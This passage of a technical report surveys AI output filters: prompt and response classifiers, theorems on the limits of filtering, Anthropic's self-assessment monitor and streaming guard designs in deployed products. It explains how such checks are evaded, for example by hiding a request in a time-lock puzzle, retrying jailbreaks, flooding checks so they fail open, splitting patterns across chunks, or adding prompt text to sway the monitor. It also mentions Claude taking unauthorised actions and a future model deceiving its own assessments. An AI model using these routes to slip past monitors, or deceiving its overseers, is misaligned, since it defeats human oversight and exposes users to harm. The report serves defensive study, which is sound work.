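where p(y|x) is the probability of answer y, and H is 1 if that answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the joke turns out abusive in 2 answers out of 100. A prompt filter that blocks the request loses 98 harmless jokes, and one that allows it lets through 2 abusive ones. A better prompt filter could not separate them, because all 100 answers follow from the same input. Replacing the prompt filter with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt, removes this particular limit.

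In the formula, the risk also depends on the model. If developers retrain a model to answer a sensitive question without the dangerous details, the risk of that question falls. But a filter that classifies prompts by topic and apparent intent will keep blocking the question until someone changes the filter.

Intent is often missing from the text. A person planning a surprise party may ask, over several messages, when a friend usually leaves work, which café she likes and how to keep the plan secret. A stalker could ask the same questions. A filter that checks one message at a time detects nothing unusual. Wang and colleagues put filters that check the whole conversation in a separate class. These can detect the pattern, but they can't distinguish the party planner from the stalker.

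A model can also give a harmful answer to an innocent prompt by mistake. For example, a customer might ask a shop's chatbot when a parcel will arrive and get a reply that includes another customer's address. There is no sign of that problem in the question. Common training data is little help with such cases. In the datasets that Kavumba and colleagues used, unsafe answers occurred only after unsafe prompts.

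A prompt filter therefore has to block requests that might lead to harm, and many of these come from people with good reasons to ask. The problem is worst for dual-use topics, where the same knowledge has both harmful and legitimate uses. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) tested two general-purpose models, without training them for the task, on 238 legitimate questions about law and compliance that contained alarming words. One question was whether posting radical slogans on a foreign platform was a crime under a particular article of the criminal law. One model wrongly flagged 85 of the questions and the other 215. Training on matched pairs like HaloGuard's should reduce errors caused by vocabulary, but it cannot help when an honest and a dishonest user type the same words.

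### A theoretical limit on filtering

Some failures might be impossible to catch with a filter that runs much faster than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) argue this in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, which they revised for a 2026 conference as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*. They assume that the filter's developers can test the model as often as they like but cannot read its weights. The filter must also accept most prompts from some varied source of innocent requests, so it cannot block everything.

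They prove that for any such source there is a model and a second source whose prompts make that model produce harmful answers, and that no filter of this kind can distinguish those prompts from the innocent ones. A filter that accepts 99% of the innocent prompts must therefore also accept about 99% of the harmful ones.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that are quick to make but take a long time to solve, however many computers work on them at once. One proposed puzzle asks for

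r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two secret prime numbers, r is a random number below n, and mod n means the remainder after division by n. Anyone who doesn't know the primes has to square r, then square the result, and so on t times in a row. The person who made the puzzle knows the primes and can use them to take a short cut. If t is large enough, the model has time to finish the calculation and the filter doesn't. In the proof, the harmful request is behind such a puzzle, and to the filter the puzzle looks like the ordinary randomness in people's choice of words.

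Nobody has proved that such puzzles are secure. The proof also relies on one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and nobody has proved that these exist. Cryptographic assumptions sometimes fail. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that AI companies have disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some systems now in use. If the theorem's assumptions failed, its proof would no longer hold, but existing filters would not become more accurate.

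The result for filters on the answer is stronger in one respect, since it covers filters that run for longer than the model does, but it applies only where harm is hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues accept that an output filter is trivial to build if a program can easily tell whether an answer is harmful. Their example of a difficult case is a long business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of client. In the theorem, the measure of harm represents an answer's long-term consequences and may take far more computation than any filter can perform. They also prove a limit for filters that rewrite prompts, which holds if a hidden statistical pattern in the text can survive the kinds of edit the filter makes.

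Ball and colleagues conclude that filters without access to a model's internals cannot make it safe. This follows if it means that such filters cannot guarantee safety. An outside body that wants one filter to work for every model, without inspecting any of them, has to allow for the possibility that one is like the model in the proof. The proof's condition on speed is also realistic, since filters such as Llama Guard 4 are much smaller than the largest commercial models.

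The theorem has much weaker implications for a company that filters its own model. It shows that some model defeats every fast prompt filter, but the 2025 version states that this model may behave in a contrived way. The theorem doesn't show that any model in use behaves this way, or how often a real filter fails. It also doesn't cover filters that read the model's internal states or use as much computation as the model.

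Amer and colleagues make a similar point about their own impossibility result, which concerns checks on outputs. For some precisely defined policies, every check misjudges infinitely many texts, yet the average error can be made arbitrarily small. For example, a check could take a finite set of texts that covers 99.9% of what the model produces, pass the permitted texts in that set and block everything else. It would let nothing forbidden through and block a permitted text less than 0.1% of the time. The argument proves that such a check exists but doesn't give a general method for building it.

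A low average error rate is less reassuring when some users are looking for the filter's errors. If α is the probability that a request comes from an attacker, σ the probability that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the check, and λ the least damage this does, the expected damage per request is at least ασλ. If one request in 1,000 comes from an attacker and one in ten of those succeeds, at least one request in 10,000 does that damage, however accurate the filter is for everyone else. Amer and colleagues therefore recommend that policies specify a tolerated error rate, for a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary, instead of requiring that a system never produce a certain kind of text.

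## What is gained by checking the finished answer?

A classifier that checks the finished answer can read the joke a user asked for, while a prompt filter has to decide from the request alone. The classifier usually reads the prompt too, because the same words can be harmless after one question and dangerous after another. "Yes, that works well" is a fine reply to a question about cleaning a bath with vinegar, but not to one about mixing bleach and ammonia. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) therefore defines the task as deciding whether a response is unsafe given the prompt, and treats judging the prompt as a separate task.

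### Llama Guard and its successors

Meta set the pattern for these classifiers in 2023 with Llama Guard. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), it is a fine-tuned version of Llama-2-7B, an ordinary language model. It takes a list of harm categories followed by a conversation, and outputs "safe" or "unsafe", with the category if unsafe. *Benchmarking LLAMA Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 For LLM Applications* (2026) points out that fixed labels are less ambiguous than free text and easier for other software to act on. A provider can use the probability of the word "unsafe" as the score it compares with its threshold.

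The classifier is trained with supervised fine-tuning, like a model that is taught to refuse, except that the target is a label instead of an answer. Each training example contains a prompt, usually an answer, and a label from people or a stronger model. The harm categories are part of the input, so a provider can rewrite them without retraining, and Llama Guard had some success with categories that were not in its training data.

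Many later guards follow the same design. *GLiGuard* lists WildGuard, ShieldGemma, PolyGuard, NeMo Guard and Qwen3Guard alongside Llama Guard. The guards differ mainly in their base model and labels.

| Guard | Base model | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (2023) | Llama-2-7B | Safe or unsafe, with the category |
| BeaverDam (2023) | Llama-7B | Whether an answer is harmful in any of 14 categories |
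| Aegis-Guard (2024) | Llama Guard | Safe or unsafe, in a defensive and a permissive version |
| WildGuard (2024) | Mistral-7B | Harm in the prompt, harm in the answer, and whether the model refused |
| LLaDA-Guard (2026) | LLaDA-8B | Harm in the prompt or harm in the answer |

WildGuard's third label is useful because a refusal often repeats the vocabulary of the request. If someone asks how to poison a neighbour and the model declines, the exchange contains a harmful prompt and a harmless answer, so the service has no reason to block anything.

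Guards can confuse the two if unsafe answers follow only unsafe prompts in their training data, as in the datasets that Kavumba and colleagues used. A classifier trained on such data can score well by judging mostly the prompt, in which case it adds little to a prompt filter. LLaDA-Guard, which *Safety Reconstructed* introduced in September 2026, addresses this by changing the calculation. Most guards estimate the probability of a label given the text. LLaDA-Guard asks which label better explains the text. For an answer r to a prompt x, the comparison is in outline

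score = log p(r | x, unsafe) − log p(r | x, safe)

A positive score means the answer looks more like an unsafe response to its prompt than a safe one. Both terms include the prompt as context, but only the words of the answer are scored, so an alarming prompt followed by a careful answer should get a low score.

### Blocking, replacing and trying again

The simplest use of a verdict is to replace a flagged answer with a prepared one. Wang and colleagues give the example "Sorry, I cannot assist with that". The user then gets nothing useful, even if the request was innocent and only this answer was bad.

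The service can instead ask the model for another answer. Suppose that 2 in 100 answers to the request for a joke are abusive, and that the classifier catches 90% of abusive jokes and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. On average, about 93 of 100 first attempts pass, including 0.2 abusive ones. If the service keeps generating until a joke passes, every user gets a joke, and the share of abusive ones falls from 2% to about 0.2%. The service generates only 7% more jokes to do this.

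Retrying is much riskier after a successful jailbreak. If a prompt produces harmful answers 90% of the time, the same classifier lets a harmful answer through on 9% of first attempts. The attacker's chance of success rises to about 16% with one automatic retry and to 49% with unlimited retries, because each attempt gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake. These figures assume its errors on different attempts are independent. A service that retries should therefore set a low limit, and it could skip the retry if the prompt also looked suspicious.

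### What the complete text adds

A classifier that reads the complete answer can weigh all of it at once, which helps because some answers become harmful, or harmless, only near the end. A model may write a convincing phishing email and then explain the signs that give it away. A list of ingredients may be innocuous until the last one. Personal information can also build up, as when the first paragraph gives someone's employer, the third their street and the fifth the time they leave home.

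Having the complete text also lets the service repair an answer, but it first has to find the part that broke the rule. A rule that matches telephone numbers returns the exact position of each match, while a classifier that outputs only "unsafe" gives no position. The service could rerun the classifier with each sentence removed in turn to see which removal lowers the score, but an answer of 15 sentences would need 15 more runs. Another option is a guard that writes out its reasons. *GLiGuard* mentions GuardReasoner, which adds explicit reasoning steps to the verdict.

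PLLuM, a family of 18 Polish language models with published weights, has a guard that combines rules and classifiers to correct and filter output. The guard is meant to catch factual and ethical faults as well as unsafe content, and it has separate functions for correcting a response and removing personal data (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, *PLLuM*, 2025). The models also support an assistant that answers citizens' questions about public services. If an otherwise useful answer about a permit contains a stranger's telephone number, removing the number serves the citizen better than refusing to answer.

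A repaired answer needs another check. Replacing a dentist's name with a placeholder does not hide who she is if the next sentence describes her as the only dentist in a named village. A language model that rewrites the passage can also introduce a new fault. A service can repeat the repair and the check a fixed number of times, then send a prepared message if the answer still fails.

All of this depends on the provider holding back the whole answer until it has been checked. In a streamed answer, the name may already be on the reader's screen when the model generates the sentence about the village. The provider can then repair only the text still in its buffer, and if that is not enough, it has to stop the stream.

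### Checking before delivery or after it

A finished-answer classifier can act as a gate, which holds the answer until it passes, or as a review, which examines the exchange after the reader has received the answer. The same model can do both jobs, but only a gate can keep a failing answer from reaching the reader.

Checking the finished answer before releasing it protects the person who made the request, provided the classifier detects the harm. The answer can't be streamed, but that matters little if nobody is watching the text arrive, as when a company has a model summarise 10,000 documents overnight.

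A review causes no delay, but it cannot protect the reader of the answer being reviewed. Its main advantage is that it can cover many conversations at once. Someone who splits a fraud into 200 ordinary-looking requests may never trigger a check on a single answer, but the fraud is easier to spot when the requests are viewed together. Anthropic has used this approach since at least 2024. Axios' *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse* (2024) describes Clio, a tool that extracts features such as the topic and length of each conversation, groups similar conversations, and gives each group a title and summary. Human analysts then look for groups that suggest abuse, such as one titled "generate misleading content for campaign fundraising emails".

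Analysts' findings can lead to action against an account and to better safeguards, so a harmful answer that got past every check can help prevent similar ones later. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including a network of fake dating apps and surveillance systems for tracking dissidents. In each case, the company used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, flagged outputs can lead developers to update the reward models used in training or adjust the standing instructions given to a deployed model.

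Reviews can also cover periods when another safeguard was missing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Claude Sonnet 5 later scanned the human side of these exchanges for Anthropic and flagged 1,197 transcripts. The scan could identify people who had asked worrying questions but could not undo any answers they had received. Because it covered only what people wrote, it would also have missed a dangerous answer to an innocent-looking question.

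A review needs access to past conversations, and some business customers do not allow Anthropic to keep theirs. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a tool for these customers that entered public testing in November 2026. It checks for misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage.

### Anthropic's self-assessment

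Reviewing every conversation with a separate model takes a lot of computation, because that model has to read each conversation from the beginning, along with the rules it applies. In 2025, Anthropic said that one standalone classifier used about 25% as much computation as the model it monitored. In October 2026, the company described a method that uses less computation, in which Claude assesses its own conversations.

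*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds a short instruction to the conversation after each response, such as "Please reflect on the safety of this conversation". Claude then records whether there was a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm involved, how urgently a person should review the conversation and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. The user doesn't see the instruction or the assessment, and neither is kept in the conversation afterward.

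The method takes little computation because the server can reuse its key-value cache (KV cache). This cache stores intermediate results for every token already processed, so the server doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token. When Claude finishes an answer, the cache already covers almost the whole conversation, and the server has to process only the added instruction and the few tokens of the assessment.

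As a rough illustration, suppose a conversation is 20,000 tokens long and a separate classifier is one tenth the size of the main model. The classifier needs about as much computation to read the conversation as the main model needs for 2,000 tokens. If the instruction and the assessment total 100 tokens, self-assessment takes a twentieth of that computation, even though the much larger model does it. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports a measured increase of under 2% of the computation spent on running the model.

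The same article describes two stages of training. A stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the full safety rules and wrote example assessments, which the developers used for supervised fine-tuning. They calculated the loss only on the assessment, so that Claude would not learn to imitate the harmful parts of the conversations. Reinforcement learning then rewarded a valid format, the correct verdict, category and subcategory, a correct statement of whether Claude had refused, and a priority score close to the stronger model's.

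On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so harms that both miss don't lower the 78%, and harms that only self-assessment catches count as false positives.

Larger models did better. In a test of four model sizes reported by 凤凰网, recall rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest, again with 1% false positives. The 96% is well above Fable 5's 78%, so the figures probably come from different tests. In another experiment, the developers removed all examples of cyberattacks or of financial fraud from the training data, and recall on the missing category hardly fell. Claude apparently relied more on its general understanding of harm than on the examples. Smaller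 specialised guards have often failed to generalise beyond their training examples, sometimes missing harmful questions written in a simple code.

Even a 1% false positive rate is high for a company with many users. If 1,000 out of a million conversations were harmful, self-assessment would flag 780 of them, along with about 10,000 harmless ones. Anthropic therefore groups the flags by organisation each night and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in one day to its safety staff.

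Grouping makes the flags much more informative. If staff look at any account with at least three flags in 20 conversations, and errors are independent, an honest account would reach three flags about once in 1,000 days. An account with five harmful conversations among the 20 would reach it about 93% of the time. In practice, errors cluster. A security researcher who asks about software flaws all day may set off repeated false alarms, so grouping could make that person look worse. Anthropic can reduce this problem by listing the systems a user has permission to test in a note added to the assessment instruction. According to 凤凰网, Claude then stops flagging work on those systems but still flags attacks on others.

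Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, and has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. 凤凰网 describes several cases. One business customer's traffic contained more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September, self-assessment led to a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to automate scams in which criminals win victims' trust online before taking their money. It also detected attempts to extract Claude's reasoning to train other models, and cases in which Claude had taken actions the user had not authorised.

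### Can a model judge its own conversation?

In self-assessment, a model that a user has talked into giving a harmful answer must then judge whether the conversation was harmful. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, calls this a circular dependency. A separate moderation model may understand the conversation less well, but the jailbreak has not already worked on it. Self-assessment helps only if the added instruction makes the model stop accepting the attacker's framing.

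There is some reason to think that a model can often recognise harm in its own finished answer. Recognising harm and declining to produce it are different tasks, and models sometimes answer questions that they would correctly classify as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* found that models' internal states distinguished harmful from harmless answers even when the models seldom refused to continue. A model that has been jailbroken into answering may therefore still judge its answer harmful when asked to check it.

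The evidence from deliberate attacks is less encouraging. 凤凰网 reports that when the developers tested self-assessment as a live block, it reduced the attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. According to the article, this is because a blocked attacker learns at once what triggered the block and can try new wordings until one works. A hidden review gives the attacker no such signal, which makes it harder to adapt. It is still possible, since anyone can now read that the assessment takes place and add text to a prompt to influence it.

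Zhang and colleagues present self-assessment as one layer of defence among several, so that other safeguards limit the damage if it fails. O’Shei also recommends combining it with fixed external controls that the model cannot override by persuasion. Self-assessment is least reliable for detecting the model's own misconduct. 凤凰网 notes that a future model able to deceive people in its answers could also deceive them in its assessments, and that Claude may have inherited the blind spots of the stronger model that trained it.

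## How is an answer held back, stopped or rewritten while it streams?

A streaming guard holds back only a small piece of the answer at a time, so the reader can start reading while the model is still generating the rest.

### From buffer to reader

The serving software repeats four steps until the answer ends:

1. It adds the model's new tokens to a buffer that the reader cannot see.
2. When the buffer contains enough text, such as a sentence or 200 tokens, the software passes that chunk to a check, usually with some or all of the earlier answer.
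3. If the chunk passes, the software sends it to the reader.
4. If the chunk fails, the software withholds it. It can then end the stream, drop the chunk and carry on, or send other text in its place.

Frost adds a rule that the filter stays in its blocked state after a block, so harmless text that the model generates later cannot reopen the stream.

The model can keep writing during the check. In Yu and colleagues' system, the reader receives the first sentence while the guard checks the second and the model writes the third. The check delays only the first sentence, provided the guard checks a sentence faster than the model writes one. If the second sentence fails, the software can discard it along with whatever the model has written of the third.

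### What a monitor can enforce

Computer scientists studied this kind of control, which they call runtime enforcement, long before language models. A monitor watches a program's actions one at a time and intervenes before a forbidden action takes effect. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analyses monitors that can only terminate the program, and models them as security automata, which change state as actions arrive. One example enforces the rule that a program must not send messages after it has read a file. The automaton starts in a state that permits both actions. Reading a file moves it to a second state that doesn't permit sending, so an attempt to send then terminates the program.

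Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that a particular bad thing never happens. If a sequence of actions σ breaks a rule P of this kind, every longer sequence that begins with σ breaks it too:

not P(σ) ⇒ not P(σ followed by τ), for every τ

"The answer never contains this telephone number" is a safety property, because nothing the model writes later can remove the number. "Every dosage comes with a warning" is not a safety property, because an answer that breaks the rule by giving a dosage can still satisfy it by adding a warning a sentence later. If a monitor stops the answer at the dosage, it cuts off good answers, but if it lets the dosage through, the answer may end without a warning.

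Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, gave monitors more powers.

| Monitor | End the program | Drop an action | Add an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation automaton | Yes | No | No |
| Suppression automaton | Yes | Yes | No |
| Insertion automaton | Yes | No | Yes |
| Edit automaton | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An edit automaton can also replace an action by dropping it and adding another. Ligatti and colleagues require any monitor to be sound, meaning that everything it lets out obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the meaning of any sequence that already obeyed the rule. A streaming guard that misses harmful text is not sound, and one that interrupts a harmless answer is not transparent.

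The extra powers don't let a monitor enforce more properties if it has to release each acceptable action before it considers the next and the program can produce any sequence of actions. Under those conditions, all four monitors can enforce exactly the safety properties. To repair a sequence that breaks the rule for now, the monitor has to change it, which rules out any continuation that would have made the original acceptable.

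An edit automaton with a buffer can enforce every rule that a program can decide. It holds back actions until the sequence so far obeys the rule, then releases them together. In the dosage example, the monitor holds the dosage until the warning arrives and then sends both. If the answer ends without the warning, the reader gets only the part before the dosage. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a market where a customer must pay for the apples they take. The monitor holds back whichever comes first, the taking or the payment, until the other follows.

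That theorem doesn't limit the size of the buffer. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) cites a later proof that edit automata with a finite number of states can enforce only some of the rules that a finite-memory machine can check. A larger buffer also makes the reader wait longer. If a rule depends on the last sentence, the monitor may have to hold the whole answer, which makes it a classifier of finished answers.

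A monitor can send a dosage to the reader at once and hold back only the token that marks the end of the answer. If the model has not written a standard warning by then, the monitor adds one before releasing the token. Ligatti and colleagues prove that when the possible sequences are restricted, as they are here, being able to insert actions can let a monitor enforce more rules without delaying valid actions. But adding text works only for rules that require the answer to include something, because it cannot remove what the reader already has, such as a telephone number.

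The theory also assumes that a program can decide whether a sequence obeys the rule. A program can do this for a rule about telephone numbers, but a guard can only estimate whether the meaning of a text is harmful.

### Changing the next token or changing the sent text

A service can alter an answer instead of stopping it by acting before or after a token becomes part of the model's context, with very different effects on the rest of the answer.

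The simplest way to intervene before a token is chosen is to ban it. The software sets the token's probability to zero and draws from the others. This is crude because a model can often spell a banned word with several shorter tokens, and the banned token may also occur in harmless words. Activation steering changes the probabilities indirectly. The software adds a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the model's internal states to make some kinds of text more likely. According to Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic announced that it would use this method, among others, as a hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5, then reversed the decision within 48 hours.

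A third approach, safety-aware decoding, estimates where each possible token would lead. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, define the value V of an unfinished answer as the probability that the model would complete it safely. Their filter removes every candidate token that would take V below a threshold c, and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1:

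p_c(y_t | x, y_<t) = p(y_t | x, y_<t) · 1{V ≥ c} / Z

Here 1{V ≥ c} is 1 if the token meets the threshold and 0 otherwise, and Z is the total probability of the tokens that meet it. Suppose a user asks how to clean bathroom tiles and the model has written "Spray the tiles with vinegar, then add". It gives "water" a probability of 0.5, "bleach" 0.3 and "salt" 0.2. Bleach and vinegar together release chlorine gas, so the value after "bleach" might be 0.1, compared with more than 0.9 for the others. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter removes "bleach", and the probabilities of "water" and "salt" rise to 0.71 and 0.29.

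Earlier methods often shift the probability of every token in proportion to its estimated safety, so they also alter answers that were safe anyway. Einbinder and colleagues prove a limit on how often their filter does this. The share of safe answers in which V ever falls below the threshold is at most

c / (1 − c) · E[(1 − p) / p]

where p is the probability that the unfiltered model answers a given prompt safely, and E is the average over the prompts behind the safe answers. If p were 0.95 for every prompt, a threshold of 0.5 would disturb at most 5.3% of safe answers, and a threshold of 0.2 at most 1.3%. The guarantee requires the true value of V. In practice a classifier estimates it, so the researchers also give a procedure for choosing the threshold on a separate set of safe answers. The filter needs more computation than a check on each chunk, because it has to score tokens the model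 might choose as well as those it does choose.

Software can also insert words for the model to continue from. In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026), the software rejects a reasoning model's step if its safety score falls below a threshold, then adds the phrase "Wait, think safely". Intervening in a few early steps was enough to turn jailbroken reasoning toward a safe answer.

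In all these methods the model continues from the altered text, so the rest of the answer can fit it. But a filter in the transport layer changes only the copy sent to the reader. The model continues from its original words, so the reader's version of the answer begins to differ from the model's. In the next example, the model has chosen "bleach" and the filter replaces the dangerous sentence.

| Sentence | In the model's context | On the reader's screen |
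|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spray the tiles with vinegar. | Spray the tiles with vinegar. |
| 2 | Add bleach. | Rinse them with water. |
| 3 | Leave the mixture for ten minutes. | Leave the mixture for ten minutes. |

Each sentence on the reader's screen is harmless, but the third makes no sense because it refers to a mixture that the others don't mention. If the reader asks what the mixture was, the reply depends on which version the service includes in the conversation history. With the original version, the model may answer "vinegar and bleach" and undo the filter's edit. With the edited version, the model has to guess, because the conversation never says what was mixed, and it could guess bleach.

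The service can avoid this by stopping the model, putting the replacement sentence into its context and letting it continue from there. The service must then discard everything the model generated after the original sentence, along with the cached calculations for it, and the reader waits while the model writes a new continuation. Schneider considered a similar option for ordinary programs, in which the monitor notifies the program of a forbidden step so that the program can substitute another.

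An application builder who receives only text from a model cannot choose its tokens, so changing the text afterwards may be the only way to edit it. This works best when the rest of the answer doesn't depend on the changed words, as with a telephone number in a list of contacts. It works badly for a tool call, because the program that receives the call expects an exact format. LiteLLM is a gateway, a server that sits between an application and the models it uses. According to LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails*, the gateway can scan a tool call's arguments but never rewrites them, because a rewrite can make them unreadable to the receiving program. If the policy would mask something in the arguments, LiteLLM blocks the call instead.

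### How deployed services stream

Most providers offer a choice between checking text before delivery and delivering it immediately, but their defaults differ. The next table compares LiteLLM with four other products. AWS documents the settings for Amazon Bedrock, which hosts models, and Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes those for Azure OpenAI. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* covers NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for application builders. The fourth product is another gateway, run by LangWatch.

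| Product | Default when the answer streams | Other options | After a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Checks each chunk, then sends it | Sends at once and checks in the background | Blocks later chunks; can mask personal data only in the default mode |
| Azure OpenAI | Checks each chunk, then sends it | Sends at once and checks in the background | Ends the stream |
| NeMo Guardrails | Sends each chunk, then checks it | Checks first | Ends the stream with an error message |
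| LangWatch | Checks each chunk, waiting up to 50 milliseconds | None for the order of checking and sending | Ends the stream without an error message |
| LiteLLM with Bedrock | Holds the whole answer until it passes | Checks at intervals or once at the end | Ends the stream with a prepared message |

Bedrock cannot mask personal data in its asynchronous mode, because masking has to happen before release. Customers who rely on masking therefore have to use the synchronous mode, which delays the output. Agents have a separate setting for how often the guardrail runs. The default is after every 50 characters, or roughly ten words, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations*. A smaller interval makes the text stream more smoothly but requires more calls to the guardrail. With an interval of three characters, the sentence "Hello, I am an Agent" arrives in six pieces.

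Microsoft guarantees that Azure's asynchronous filter will send a signal within about 1,000 characters of text that breaks the policy. The filter adds messages to the stream that list the character positions it has checked. An application can use these positions to remove text from the screen, and Microsoft recommends the mode only to customers whose applications can do so. In an example from the documentation, the lyrics of "Hey Jude" begin to arrive as soon as they are requested, and the stream later ends with a notice that the filter has detected protected material. The notice covers almost 1,000 characters, from 65 to 1,056 counted from the start of the prompt. Microsoft also warns that its copyright commitment to customers might not cover material that the filter flags only after release.

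NeMo Guardrails checks streamed output only if the builder turns checking on. By default, it then sends each 200-token chunk before checking it. If the check fails, the toolkit ends the stream with an error message, but the reader already has the chunk. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* leaves the application to deal with text it has already received. The builder can change the stream_first setting to make the toolkit check each chunk before sending it.

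By default, LiteLLM waits until the model has finished and the scan is complete, then sends the whole answer at once. This prevents exposure but gives up the benefit of streaming. If the builder turns this off, LiteLLM by default scans the accumulated answer after every fifth chunk, either pausing the stream during the scan or letting it continue. If the stream continues, LiteLLM still holds back the end-of-answer signal until the last scan is complete, so a late violation produces a block message, although the reader already has the text by then.

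OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes a similarly cautious default for the company's guardrails library, which is to show nothing until every check has finished. The streaming mode shows output immediately, and OpenAI describes it as fast but less safe.

### When the check itself fails

A check can crash, lose its network connection or take too long. The software must then either release the chunk without a verdict, which is called failing open, or withhold it, which is called failing closed.

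LangWatch's check on streamed chunks always fails open. The gateway waits 50 milliseconds for a verdict. If none arrives, it forwards the chunk and records the failure for the operator. In an earlier version of its documentation, from July 2026, LangWatch said that interrupting a user's stream because of a slow check is worse than letting an occasional chunk through. Its checks on prompts and complete responses fail closed by default.

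The number of checks helps to explain this difference. If a check misses its deadline for 1% of chunks, and the delays are independent, an answer of 100 chunks has a 63% chance of at least one timeout, so a chunk filter that failed closed would interrupt most answers of that length. A single check on the complete answer, with the same failure rate, would withhold one answer in 100. Real delays tend to cluster, because a busy server is slow for many requests at once. Clustering would reduce the number of answers interrupted under a fail-closed rule, but under a fail-open rule it would leave some answers almost unchecked.

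Failing open also gives an attacker a reason to slow the check down, for instance by flooding it with requests, because a long enough delay lets text through unchecked. A service could reduce this risk by holding the chunk and retrying the check while the model continues to fill the buffer, and ending the stream only after repeated failures.

The recipient of the text may not know that a check has failed. Microsoft's *Content filtering* (October 2024 version) states that if Azure's filtering system is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering. The response still has a success status code, and the only sign of the failure is an error in a separate field. An application that doesn't read that field will treat the answer as checked. Similarly, when LangWatch's gateway successfully blocks an answer, it closes the stream without an error message, so the application has to infer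 why the text stopped.

LiteLLM fails closed in some cases. For example, when it uses Bedrock to check a request for personal data and gets an incomplete list back, it blocks the request.

### When a pattern crosses from one chunk to the next

Even if every check runs on time, a filter can miss a payment card number that is split across two chunks. A filter that recognises only complete numbers would release the first part before it found a match, and withholding the second chunk might then be too late. For example, if the first chunk contained 15 digits of a typical 16-digit card number, anyone could calculate the last digit, which is a checksum of the others.

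To mask a card number, the filter has to hold text back from the first digit until it has either the whole number or proof that the digits are something else. If the pattern has a maximum length, the filter can do this by always holding back the most recent characters. A card number with spaces takes 19 characters, so a filter that holds back the latest 18 will have the complete number before it releases the first digit. LangWatch's gateway avoids the problem by not rewriting streamed chunks, even when a check returns the verdict "modify". The company's earlier documentation advises customers to redact text in the complete response instead.

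For detection without masking, a common method is to overlap consecutive checks. NeMo Guardrails keeps the last 50 tokens of each chunk and adds them to the next check, so the first check reads tokens 1 to 200 and the second reads tokens 151 to 400. This catches a sentence that runs across the boundary. But if a violation depends on tokens 140 and 210 together, neither check reads both. According to NVIDIA, chunks of 200 to 256 tokens give the checks more context, while chunks of 128 tokens reduce the delay but are more likely to miss violations spread over several chunks.

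Frost proves that for some rules no fixed overlap is long enough. For example, a rule might forbid one word followed by another on the same line, with any amount of text between them. The model can always put more text between the two words than the overlap holds, and then the first word leaves the window before the second arrives.

For each pattern, Frost's filter keeps a finite automaton that records how much of the pattern the text has matched so far, so the filter processes each character only once. Searching the entire answer again after every chunk would also give the right result, but the total work would grow with the square of the answer's length.

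Each rule in Frost's system pairs two patterns, and the filter blocks the answer if both occur anywhere in it. Either pattern may be harmless alone, so the filter can release the first to appear, but it has to withhold the chunk that completes the second.

Word endings make matches harder to track. In the example from the beginning of this report, the rule forbids "color" and "shape" as whole words. When the text so far ends in "color", the filter can't yet tell whether the word is complete, so it distinguishes a provisional match, which the next character might cancel, from a permanent one.

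| New chunk | Match for "color" | Match for "shape" | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| "color" | Provisional | None | Release |
| "s " | None | None | Release |
| "color " | Permanent | None | Release |
| "shape" | Permanent | Provisional | Withhold |

If the filter had stored the first match permanently, an answer that contained "colors" and later "shape" would wrongly trigger the rule. In the last row, the filter blocks the answer on a provisional match, even though the next letter might have turned "shape" into "shapes". To wait for that letter, the filter would have had to release "shape" first or delay the chunk.

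Frost's main theorem is that this filter and one that searches the whole answer again after each chunk make the same decision at every step up to the first block, so they withhold the same chunk. This holds for every rule that his pattern language can express, every text and every way of dividing the text into chunks. He proves it by showing that if the stored progress gives the same matches as a fresh search before a new character, it also does so after that character, and equal matches lead to equal decisions.

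The decision can still depend on how the text is divided, although Frost suggests that the theorem rules this out. Suppose the last word in the example were "shapes". Both filters would release it if it arrived in one piece, but would block the answer at "shape" if it arrived as "shape" and then "s". To get the same result in both cases, an operator has to hold any chunk that might end mid-word until the next character arrives.

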